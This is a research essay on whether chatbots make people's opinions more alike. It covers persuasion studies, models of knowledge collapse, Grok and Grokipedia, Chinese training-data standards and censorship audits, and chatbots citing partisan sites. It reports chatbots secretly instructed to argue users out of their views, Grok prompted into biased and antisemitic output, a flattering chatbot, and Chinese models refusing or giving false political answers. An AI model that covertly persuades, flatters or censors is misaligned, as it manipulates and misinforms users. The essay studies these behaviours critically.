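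### What an opinionated chatbot does to its users

Chatbots can certainly change people's minds when someone sets them up to do so. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, talk to a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final decision. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, among people whose chatbot opposed their own party's views:

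| Service | Democrats with a conservative chatbot | Republicans with a liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All but the last of these changes are statistically significant. Participants who noticed the bias were influenced as much as those who did not, but participants who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less.

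A second task suggests how a shared slant could make people's opinions more alike. On topics that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve), the conservative chatbot increased Democrats' support but had no significant effect on Republicans', probably because they already agreed. If everyone used that chatbot, the gap between the parties on such topics would narrow. But the topics were obscure, the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards, and the chatbots were far more partisan than commercial ones.

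A writing assistant can have a similar effect without arguing with anyone. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about social media with an assistant built to favour one side. Their texts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports that in this line of research, most participants were unaware of the influence, warnings did not reduce it, and an interactive assistant changed attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text. One possible reason attitudes change is that people partly work out what they think from what they have written.

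### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested whether this influence also occurs in ordinary use. They built a chatbot service running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited 3,160 registered voters who had used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the participant's view of a universal basic income whenever it could do so naturally. The rest used the ordinary version, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

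| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's attitudes vary. The change of 1 percentage point is too small to distinguish from zero, though the change in attitudes is barely statistically significant.

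Low exposure explains much of the difference, but not all of it. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the participants it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject. When the subject did come up, the relevant sentences typically totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Yet adjusting for the participants who received no arguments only doubles the estimated effect, to 0.068. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for arguments heard more than twice as many as those with the fewest openings, but their opinions changed no more.

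This is good evidence that a company would struggle to change opinions secretly by adding an instruction to its chatbot. Participants also rated the covert version as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. The result is much weaker evidence about slow convergence. If small influences added up, the effect should have grown from week to week. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that it did, but each weekly estimate had a margin of error of 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations, about as large as the final effect, so gradual growth would have been hard to detect. Eight weeks are too few to tell whether the effect had levelled off at 0.034 or would keep growing at the same rate, reaching about 0.22 after a year (0.034 × 52/8).

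The comparison also doesn't measure any influence that the ordinary models had. Everyone in the experiment used the same two models, so if DeepSeek and Claude were slowly making their users more alike, it would have happened in every group. The chatbot also argued against each person's own view, so supporters and opponents of basic income heard opposite arguments. A slant that models share would instead expose both sides to the same arguments on hundreds of issues for years.

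### Similar wording and similar belief

The evidence that AI makes people more alike is strongest for their writing. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani review studies that found writing styles on Reddit and in scientific papers became less varied as people began to use language models. In one experiment, Indian participants who used AI suggestions to write about subjects such as food wrote essays that were more like Americans' and referred less to local rituals and symbols. In another, people who brainstormed with ChatGPT had more ideas than people who worked without it, but their ideas were less varied.

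The review's claims about reasoning are more speculative. Developers often train models to solve problems in explicit steps, and Sourati and colleagues worry that users will come to see this as the only correct way to think. Most of the research they cite on this point examines how models reason, not whether users have changed how they reason. They acknowledge a lack of studies that follow people over time.

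People can use similar wording without holding similar beliefs. If two neighbours ask ChatGPT to improve their letters to the council, one for a new bypass and one against it, the letters may share half their phrases and still disagree completely. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents submit opinions to a debate on their users' behalf. The opinions had an average similarity of 0.745 when the agents wrote them unaided, and 0.649 when the agents first interviewed their users about the topic. A council that collected the unaided opinions might overestimate how much its residents agree.

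Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model style separately from belief. Each author has a preferred style, r, and the model has a style, q. Both are lists of how often certain words and constructions appear. An author who gives the model's style a weight of λ eventually writes in a mixture of the two:

author's style = (1 − λ)r + λq

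If two authors give the model the same weight, λ, their styles differ by (1 − λ)(r₁ − r₂). With λ at 0.3, they remain 70 per cent as different as they would be without the model. The model's own style, q, cancels out, so retraining the model on what its users write changes the style they converge towards but does not bring them any closer together. This result assumes that authors' own preferences never change. If people who grew up with chatbots preferred a chatbot's style from the start, the differences could keep shrinking.

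### Knowledge collapse

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) examines what happens when each generation inherits a narrower view. Its model represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose whether to learn through traditional research, learn from AI or not learn at all. Research can find an idea anywhere on the curve, while AI costs less but only returns ideas within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle. Public knowledge is a curve fitted to the latest 100 ideas contributed. People benefit if what they learn brings that curve closer to the truth, and they estimate the value of each method from recent results.

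Every ten rounds a new generation arrives and assumes that existing public knowledge is all there is, so a loss of variety can compound across generations. On a normal curve, about 45 per cent of ideas lie beyond the AI's limits. If one generation relied entirely on AI, the spread of its ideas would be about 42 per cent of the original. If the next generation took that narrower curve as complete and also relied on AI, the spread would fall to about 17 per cent of the original (0.42²).

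Peterson measures the damage by the distance between public knowledge, p, and the truth, q:

distance = √[½ ∫(√p(x) − √q(x))² dx]

The distance is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. After nine generations, the results were as follows:

| Price of AI answers | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|
| Same as research | 0.09 |
| 20% cheaper | 0.22 |
| 50% cheaper | 0.40 |

Knowledge does not always collapse in the model. People return to research if they learn quickly that rare ideas have become valuable, and an AI that covers two standard deviations on either side of the mean does little harm. Without new generations, public knowledge loses its rarest ideas but does not keep narrowing.

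Peterson chose the AI's limits instead of measuring them, so the figures show how the mechanism works but are not predictions. Wright and colleagues found that newer models mostly make more varied claims than older ones, which suggests that real limits may be loosening. Peterson's model also counts every rare idea as part of the truth. Some rare ideas are neglected discoveries, but others are mistakes, and a society that forgot the mistakes would know more. On questions of value, there may be no true curve to compare with, though people could still lose sight of minority views.

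MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarizes a later model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, in which knowledge shrinks because people stop making the effort to learn. People who study a problem for themselves also add to what everyone knows, so if they rely on AI instead, general knowledge can fall so low that learning no longer sustains it. In the model, moderately accurate AI is then better for society than very accurate AI. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the result of such a model depends on how much people reduce their effort, which nobody had measured for it.

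Ideas from AI models can also spread undetected. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then writes an article about them. AI-text detectors would not flag the article because the journalist wrote every word, but a later model trained on it will learn ChatGPT's list. Journalists who rely on Google's top results also copy one another, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

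### Lock-in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which an AI learns beliefs from its users and repeats them back. In the paper's mathematical model, n people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each makes independent measurements and consults an AI, which forms its estimate from everyone's beliefs. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own beliefs, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence, and the loop repeats.

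Suppose an AI with n users gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Each time beliefs pass from the users to the AI and back, the weight of old evidence is multiplied by n × λ₁ × λ₂. If this number is below 1, the repeated evidence loses influence and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, early errors grow faster than new measurements can correct them, and the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 users, setting both weights to 0.05 gives 0.25, which is safe, while setting both to 0.2 gives 4.

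A model that learns from more people usually gives each of them less weight, so even a billion users would not guarantee lock-in. If it gave each of n users a weight of 1/n, the number would be just λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. People can also check facts against sources outside the loop.

The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 AI agents, whose opinions on four topics came from Reddit. The agents repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had read all their opinions, and on every topic their opinions converged near one extreme. This is weak evidence about people, because the agents were copies of one small model, were told how far to trust the authority, and received no new evidence.

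Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, measuring the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. The trend in variety turned downwards after each of three updates to the GPT models. Over the whole period, however, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, the decline after updates was statistically significant on only two of six measures. They do not know why the drops occurred. The concepts in a message are also a poor guide to opinion, since two people who ask about abortion may disagree about it.

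### Measuring the spread of opinions

A more direct test is to measure whether people's opinions are closer together after they use a chatbot. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) did this with 4,088 Americans. Most discussed policy proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and the rest talked to a chatbot about travel. The six models had very similar effects on people's opinions, as one would expect if the models resemble one another, but the opinions did not converge. Their standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 10 rose by about 0.1, which was not significantly different from the change in the travel group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans barely changed. Both the spread and the gap had shrunk in earlier experiments in which people discussed the same proposals with one another.

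Conlon and Schwardmann found convergence in a different setting. About 1,500 people made decisions such as how much money to save or to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and then either talked to a chatbot or decided without one. The chatbot tended to flatter them, and 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported their initial leaning. Even so, talking to it brought the average choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 per cent expected the groups to move apart.

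Some of this convergence came from learning, because several tasks had correct answers and the chatbot made people more accurate. But people converged about as much on tasks that depended on personal preferences. Political opinions did not converge in the same way, perhaps because people hold firmer views on taxes and voting rules than on how to divide three dollars with a stranger.

People's values can also shift in the same direction without becoming more alike. Rahman, Sadek and Desai had 150 people discuss a personal dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, with instructions that the chatbot should not recommend a decision. Another 50 read a fixed AI-written text. Afterwards, users of all three chatbots gave more weight than the readers did to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to social ones. The shift had largely disappeared by the next task. The researchers found no sign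 that people's rankings of their values, or the advice they wrote, had become more alike, although groups of 50 are too small to rule out a modest effect.

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release, liberal users' comments on one online platform became more liberal and conservative users' comments became more conservative. Their beliefs may not have changed, since chatbots may have only helped each side argue its case. In an experiment reported in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), opinions stayed more varied in a network of people than in one that mixed people with AI. The researchers ran each network only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

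None of these studies tracked how much people's opinions differed from one another over years of ordinary chatbot use. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that companies hold most of the long-term data on how people use chatbots. Outside researchers could still run an experiment. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Researchers could randomly assign people to use one shared model, a variety of models or no chatbot for a year, and survey them regularly on facts and values.

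## Controlling the training data: Grok and the Chinese rules

If models learn errors and slants from their training text, one remedy is to change the text. Elon Musk has announced plans to do this for Grok, and the Chinese government requires it of companies that offer chatbots to the public in mainland China.

### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

On 20 June 2025, Musk announced on X that xAI would use its next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain Grok on the result. He said there is "far too much garbage" in any model trained on uncorrected data (Ngo 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). He had earlier complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge*. Business Today (2025) reports that he also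 asked X users to submit "divisive facts" for training, meaning statements that are politically incorrect but, in his view, true.

The plan would be difficult even for an owner with no political aims, because the model that corrects the corpus learned from the uncorrected version. Suppose that a fraction f of the statements in a corpus are false. The model corrects a fraction d of the false statements, but it also turns a fraction w of the true ones into false ones. After the rewrite:

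share of false statements = f(1 − d) + (1 − f)w

Suppose the model corrects 80 per cent of the false statements and makes 5 per cent of the true ones false. Rewriting a gossip forum in which 20 per cent of statements are false would cut that share to 8 per cent, but rewriting an encyclopedia in which 2 per cent are false would raise the share to 5.3 per cent. The plan becomes more realistic as models improve and introduce fewer errors. But a model is least likely to correct the false statements that its own training text repeats consistently, like the false rule in Krestnikov's experiment.

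Rewriting could also make the remaining errors more alike. If ten web pages give ten different wrong dates for a battle, a model is unlikely to learn any one of them. But if Grok rewrites all ten with the same wrong date, the next model will learn it easily.

The "divisive facts" could introduce Kelly's bias of representation even if they were all true. For example, people might send in accurate figures on the crimes immigrants committed but none on the taxes immigrants paid.

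### Changes to Grok's instructions

It is unclear whether xAI has carried out the retraining. Grok's best-known failures came from changes to its system prompt, which a company can edit in minutes. The Decoder reports that in February 2025 an xAI employee instructed Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI confirmed the change but called it unauthorized. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI again blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt.

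In July, Grok produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". *It's Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias* (Humphreys, 2025) quotes its reported instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. *Is AI Born Biased?*, a Detroit News opinion piece, traces the new instructions to Musk's reported dislike of some correct answers about right-wing political violence.

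These failures are not evidence against cleaning up training data, because xAI had changed the instructions, not the data. If anything, the July failure slightly supports cleaning, since a model trained on less antisemitic text might have produced less of it. However, a model also needs some examples in its training data to recognize antisemitism.

One failure can't establish Humphreys's conclusion that attempts to correct a bias necessarily replace it with a different one. When the Polarization Research Lab's researchers told models to be neutral, Americans saw less slant in the answers. xAI's instruction was much less even-handed, because it told Grok to distrust one group of sources.

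It is also hard to tell whether xAI's changes have made Grok more accurate. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports a test of four chatbots on more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 52 per cent of Grok's answers about elections contained an error, compared with 36 per cent for the four chatbots together. Grok's biased answers mostly leaned right, while the others' leaned left. But Werdmuller's *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* describes a test on the 2026 Scottish election in which Grok did best, with errors in 9 per cent of its answers against an average of 44 per cent. Putting the same questions to older and newer versions of Grok would be more informative than comparing it with other companies' models.

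### Grokipedia

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes, is the closest public example of the rewriting Musk described. It launched on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Musk said the method was to research the rest of the internet and "correct the Wikipedia articles, fix mistakes, but also add a lot more context".

*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compares Grokipedia with Wikipedia. Triedman had downloaded 99.8 per cent of Grokipedia within three days of its launch, according to Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites*. Much of Grokipedia's text closely followed Wikipedia's, but its articles were much longer and cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted. Outside scholars also rate these sources as low in quality, so the criticism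 doesn't rest only on the editors' ratings, which Musk could say are part of the bias he wants to remove. The sources include the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront. An article about neo-Nazis might reasonably cite it to show what they believe, so how Grokipedia uses such citations matters as well as how many there are.

A second comparison, which began as Yasseri and Mohammadi's *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (2025), appeared in the journal PNAS in 2026. It covered 17,790 of the most-edited articles on English Wikipedia. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) reports that Grok had extensively rewritten 66 per cent of the articles and left the rest close to the originals. It also reports that the news sources Grokipedia cited leaned left about as much as Wikipedia's overall, and that Grokipedia consistently cited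 more right-leaning sources only on religion, history, literature and art. If Musk aimed to remove a left-wing slant from Wikipedia, Grok has done so for some subjects but not for most.

These comparisons measure the sources' politics and reputation, not the accuracy of the text. PolitiFact examined accuracy more directly. Where Grokipedia's articles differed from Wikipedia's, PolitiFact found new text that the citations did not support, text with no references, and misleading or opinionated claims. Digital Watch's *Grokipedia articles show selective political divergence from Wikipedia, research finds* adds that Grokipedia has fewer references per 1,000 words, which makes its changes harder to check. But Wikipedia contains unsupported sentences too. Musk's plan depends on how often Grok corrects an error and how often it introduces one. To measure both fairly, experts could mark the Wikipedia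 and Grokipedia versions of a random sample of the sentences Grok changed, without knowing which version was which.

### What China requires of training data

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require companies to use lawful sources and to increase the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. Companies must also guard against discrimination when they select data. But the same rules require AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image. A true report can harm the nation's image, so a company may have to choose between these requirements.

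A national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), turns these principles into numbers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei's cloud business helped to draft it. For training data, it defines "illegal and unhealthy" information by a list of 29 risks, which range from incitement to overthrow the socialist system to pornography, sex discrimination and copyright infringement. A company has to screen its data in four steps:

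1. Before collecting from a source, such as a web domain or an open dataset, it checks a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the content is prohibited, it may not use the source.
2. After collecting the data, it samples each source again and discards any that exceeds 5 per cent.
3. It filters everything that remains, using keywords, classification software or human checks.
4. For a final assessment, people check at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and 96 per cent must be clean. Software checks at least 10 per cent of the data, and 98 per cent of that must be clean.

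The keyword list needs at least 10,000 entries, and the company should update it every week.

A sample of 4,000 items is large enough even for a corpus of billions of documents, because the precision of a random sample depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. If 5 per cent of a corpus is prohibited, a sample of 4,000 will contain about 200 prohibited items, with a standard deviation of √(4,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 14. The corpus passes only if checkers find 160 or fewer, which would happen about one time in 500. Deciding which items are prohibited is harder than drawing the sample.

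Rejecting whole sources also removes much acceptable text. If 6 per cent of a news site's 100,000 articles are prohibited, rejecting the site excludes the 94,000 that are allowed. Companies that use foreign data, which includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must "reasonably" combine it with domestic data, but the standard sets no ratio.

Removing very little text can change the balance of opinion on a subject, even if all the remaining text is accurate. Suppose that 100 documents in a corpus of 100,000 discuss a government policy, half favourably and half critically. If a filter removes 45 of the critical documents, the corpus shrinks by less than 0.05 per cent, but 91 per cent of the remaining documents about the policy (50 out of 55) are favourable.

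A companion standard on data for pretraining and later training took effect on the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standard*. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated a draft, and its summary, *Cybersecurity Technology*, explains that "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

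The main standard also covers a model's answers. At least 90 per cent of sampled answers must be free of the listed risks, and companies must bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Scientific knowledge and mainstream perception are different criteria, because on a question of values the mainstream view is just the popular one. Companies must also test the model on at least 500 questions that it should answer, some about China's political system, so they can't comply simply by making it refuse everything political. In its introduction to the finished standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), CSET doubts how far China can enforce the stricter measures, given how fiercely its AI companies compete.

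### How Chinese models answer

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. They drew the questions from events that China had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When they asked in Chinese, the models refused at these rates:

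| Model | Refusals |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% |
| Five American models | 0–3% |

About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison in China, as a Japanese scientist known for contributions to nuclear weapons technology.

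Gaps in the training data could explain the mistake about Liu, because a model trained on little text about someone is more likely to invent an answer. They explain refusals less well, since developers normally produce those in post-training or with a separate filter. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics, records cases in which DeepSeek's service returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. That message came from a filter, which changing the training data would not have removed.

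Pan and Xu tried to separate the possible causes of the refusals. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if censorship had left gaps in the Chinese-language web. But the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. That second difference shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not just worse at answering questions. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least, although its academic origins may explain that. Pan and Xu warn that they cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals.

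The regulator does interfere with training data. It reported that during a campaign in 2025, BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict rules for collecting web pages. But that campaign can't explain BaiChuan's high refusal rate, because Pan and Xu tested a version from 2023.

Other tests suggest that Chinese developers have not removed all the text that contradicts the Party. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26 per cent of a set of Party talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The model had evidently learned other accounts of the same subjects. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* describes an earlier CAISI test, in which DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Party narratives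 four times as often as American models did. The American government has an interest in such results, but researchers elsewhere can repeat the tests on the many Chinese models that are open-weight.

Evidence conflicts on whether other developers can undo the censorship. *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance in them. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Naseh and colleagues in which DeepSeek-R1's censorship carried over to models distilled from it, which are trained on its outputs. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, and a model distilled from it that acknowledged the camps. The results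 may differ because a distilled model keeps much of what it learned in its own pretraining, and because some developers distil only answers about subjects such as mathematics.

### The case for curation

An uncurated corpus is not neutral either, because the people who post most have the most influence. Deleting duplicates would reduce the influence of widely copied state media without anyone having to judge whether an article was true.

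Some training text is plainly prejudiced. The Detroit News piece describes research in which ChatGPT rated Mississippi, the state with the largest share of black residents, as the laziest state, and African countries as the least intelligent. It attributes some of these answers to racist ideas in the training text. Removing false claims about a group's intelligence corrects an error, and developers can do it without agreeing about politics.

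Adding text requires less judgement than removing it. Humphreys gives the example of the Dewey decimal system, which devotes about 65 of its 100 sections on religion to Christianity and one to Islam, because the library where it originated focused strongly on Christianity. A librarian can add sections on Islam without deciding which religion is true. Similarly, a developer can add writing by people whom the web underrepresents without deciding whether they are right.

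Such additions matter most in languages with little text online. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 documents about a country's government in the national language, and 800 of them repeat state media. Adding 1,000 independent documents would cut the state's share from 80 to 40 per cent. The same addition would barely change a corpus of a million English documents. But independent writing is hard to find where the government controls the press, and much of it may come from exiles, who have their own political views.

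Curation is also easier to defend when outsiders can inspect it. Ceron and colleagues could measure the political content of three corpora only because the developers had published them. Researchers could find fault with Grokipedia because anyone can read it. Chinese companies, by contrast, must explain the sources of their data to regulators when asked, who must keep commercial secrets confidential.

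The European Union's AI Act of 2024 controls training data more mildly. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, it requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination. The developer of a tool that ranks applications for nursing jobs can check whether its data is representative by comparing it with the people who apply. A general chatbot has no single purpose, so its training data has no obvious population to represent. For general-purpose models, the Act instead requires developers to publish a summary of the content they trained on, but leaves the choice of content to them. MPF points out that Europeans may still read Chinese government narratives in a chatbot's answers without knowing that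 its developer built it on a Chinese model.

### Who decides what is an error?

Humphreys compares AI models to maps, all of which distort the world. The map in many classrooms makes Greenland look about as large as Africa, which is 14 times larger. A map-maker can show areas correctly by distorting shapes instead, and which distortion to accept depends on what the map is for. But the statement that Greenland is as large as Africa is false whichever map one prefers, so a curator can safely delete it from the training data.

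Claims that mix facts and values are much harder to handle. A curator who deleted every article arguing that immigration increases crime would remove some false statements, but also some accurate local figures and one side of a debate about who should be allowed to settle in a country. China's standard makes this worse by listing false information and harm to the national image as the same general kind of risk, so an accurate report about the detention of Uyghurs could count as prohibited content. Musk reportedly objected to correct answers about political violence. In both cases, the people deciding what counted as an error had a stake in the answer.

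If a developer mistakenly removes a fact from a corpus, everyone who uses the resulting model may miss it, whereas if a newspaper editor wrongly cuts a fact, readers can still find it in other papers. Users are also less likely to notice an omission than a false statement. A company can reverse a bad system prompt within hours, but retraining a large model is slow and expensive. Saeedeh Mohammadi points out in Trinity College Dublin's announcement that developers use online encyclopedias to train new models, so Grok's revisions may spread to other companies' models and reach people who never use Grok.

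The same reach is an advantage when the correction is right, since removing a dangerous medical myth once would help everybody. So central curation is reasonable for claims that evidence can easily settle, but risky for other claims.

### Sources outside the training data

Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, and controlling the training data does not control what they find there. In September 2026, analysts at NewsGuard published an audit of how seven chatbots handled questions about the American midterm elections. They based the questions on recent coverage by 12 "pink slime" sites, partisan websites that pose as independent local news. Six of the sites leaned left and six leaned right. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the results, which work out as follows if each chatbot gave 24 of the 168 answers:

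| Chatbot | Answers that cited a pink slime site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 |
| Claude | 12 of 24 |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 |
| Grok | 7 of 24 |

In all, 48 per cent of the answers cited such a site, and only one answer mentioned that the site was partisan. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones, but the analysts think this may be because the left-leaning sites published far more.

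NewsGuard chose subjects that the sites had covered, so the audit does not show that chatbots cite these sites in half of all answers about elections. The samples are also too small to rank chatbots with similar scores. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) notes that NewsGuard has a stake in the problem because it sells source ratings, and that the audit measured citations, not effects on voters. A partisan site can report a candidate's position accurately, but the answers left out the site's political backing, much as chatbots omit the origin of what they learned from state media.

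Better training data could not have kept such sites out of chatbots' answers. The publisher of the Alaska Independent, a partisan site aimed at the state's Senate race, registered its web address only on 30 May 2026, according to Novaknown. A model that finished training before then could not have learned from the site but could still find it in a search. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a Washington Post test of how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, an AI-built website that one man runs. ChatGPT cited it in 22 per cent of answers about the election and Copilot in 75 per cent. Claude at first relied on non-profit voter guides, but by the Post's second round of tests it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief too.

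Falsehoods can reach chatbots in the same way. On 20 October 2026, a fake video accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its claims within two weeks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. But chatbots do not always repeat such claims. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard researchers tested chatbots and search engines with 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines.

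Developers can influence what their chatbots find by choosing which sources to trust. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that ChatGPT picked up a group of these sites while Google's products avoided promoting them. A company that ranks sources still has to decide which ones are reliable, but it can revise that decision without retraining the model. It can also help users judge a source for themselves by showing it to them and naming its backers.

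## Letting people choose among models

LeCun argues that no AI system can seem unbiased to everyone, and he would rather have many different systems than one corrected system. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he predicted that AI assistants would soon handle almost everything people read or look up, even menus, which smart glasses would translate. In his view, if a few companies on the American west coast make all those assistants, they will control most of what people learn. He thinks AI needs diversity for the same reason democracies need a free and diverse press.

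The obstacle is cost, since only a few companies can afford to train a strong base model. LeCun's answer is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A government, a charity or a group of citizens can train such a model further on its own text, which is far cheaper than starting from scratch. He mentioned a project, funded by a founder of Infosys, to adapt Meta's Llama 2 to India's 22 official languages. A former colleague of his was working on models in Senegal's local languages, so that people without a doctor could get medical information. He therefore wants diversity in languages and skills as well as in political opinions.

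All these models would share a minimum set of guardrails against dangerous or toxic output, which LeCun described as "basic things that everybody would agree on". Each community could then add its own. The guardrails are the least developed part of the proposal. LeCun had in mind a future kind of AI that would choose each answer by optimizing an objective that includes the guardrails. Today, someone who can further train an open-weight model can also train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. LeCun also did not list accuracy among the guardrails, so a model that gave voters the wrong election date might still meet them.

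### Project Tapestry and national models

Fridman asked how Meta could afford to give its models away. LeCun replied that Meta already had a huge customer base and could earn money from services built on them. His original plan relied on Meta, whose strategy has since changed. LeCun has left the company, and *LLM-pilled*, French Tech Journal's report on his 2026 talk at the VivaTech fair in Paris, describes Meta as having "clammed up" while Chinese labs took the lead in open models. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he says the West no longer has a credible provider of open AI platforms.

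His new plan is Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance (2026), a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organizations, launched in April with LeCun as chief science adviser. It aims to let countries and institutions train a model together without handing over their data:

1. Each partner trains a copy of a shared base model on its own data and computers.
2. It sends the resulting parameters, but not the data, to a central hub.
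3. The hub merges the partners' parameters into an improved base model and sends it back.
4. Any partner can train the base model further to make a version that it owns and controls.

A national library could then contribute archives it would never publish. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*, LeCun told the United Nations that most nations cannot afford their own large models. He said that without an alternative, a handful of American and Chinese assistants would narrow the world's opinions, cultures and languages.

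The first result came on 1 September 2026, when AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* reported that organizations in India, Australia and the United States had trained models together without moving any training data. When the sites merged their parameters half as often, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site had faster computers than the Australian one, finished first, and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. If that pattern continued, countries with slow computers, which the project is most meant to help, might have little influence on the shared model.

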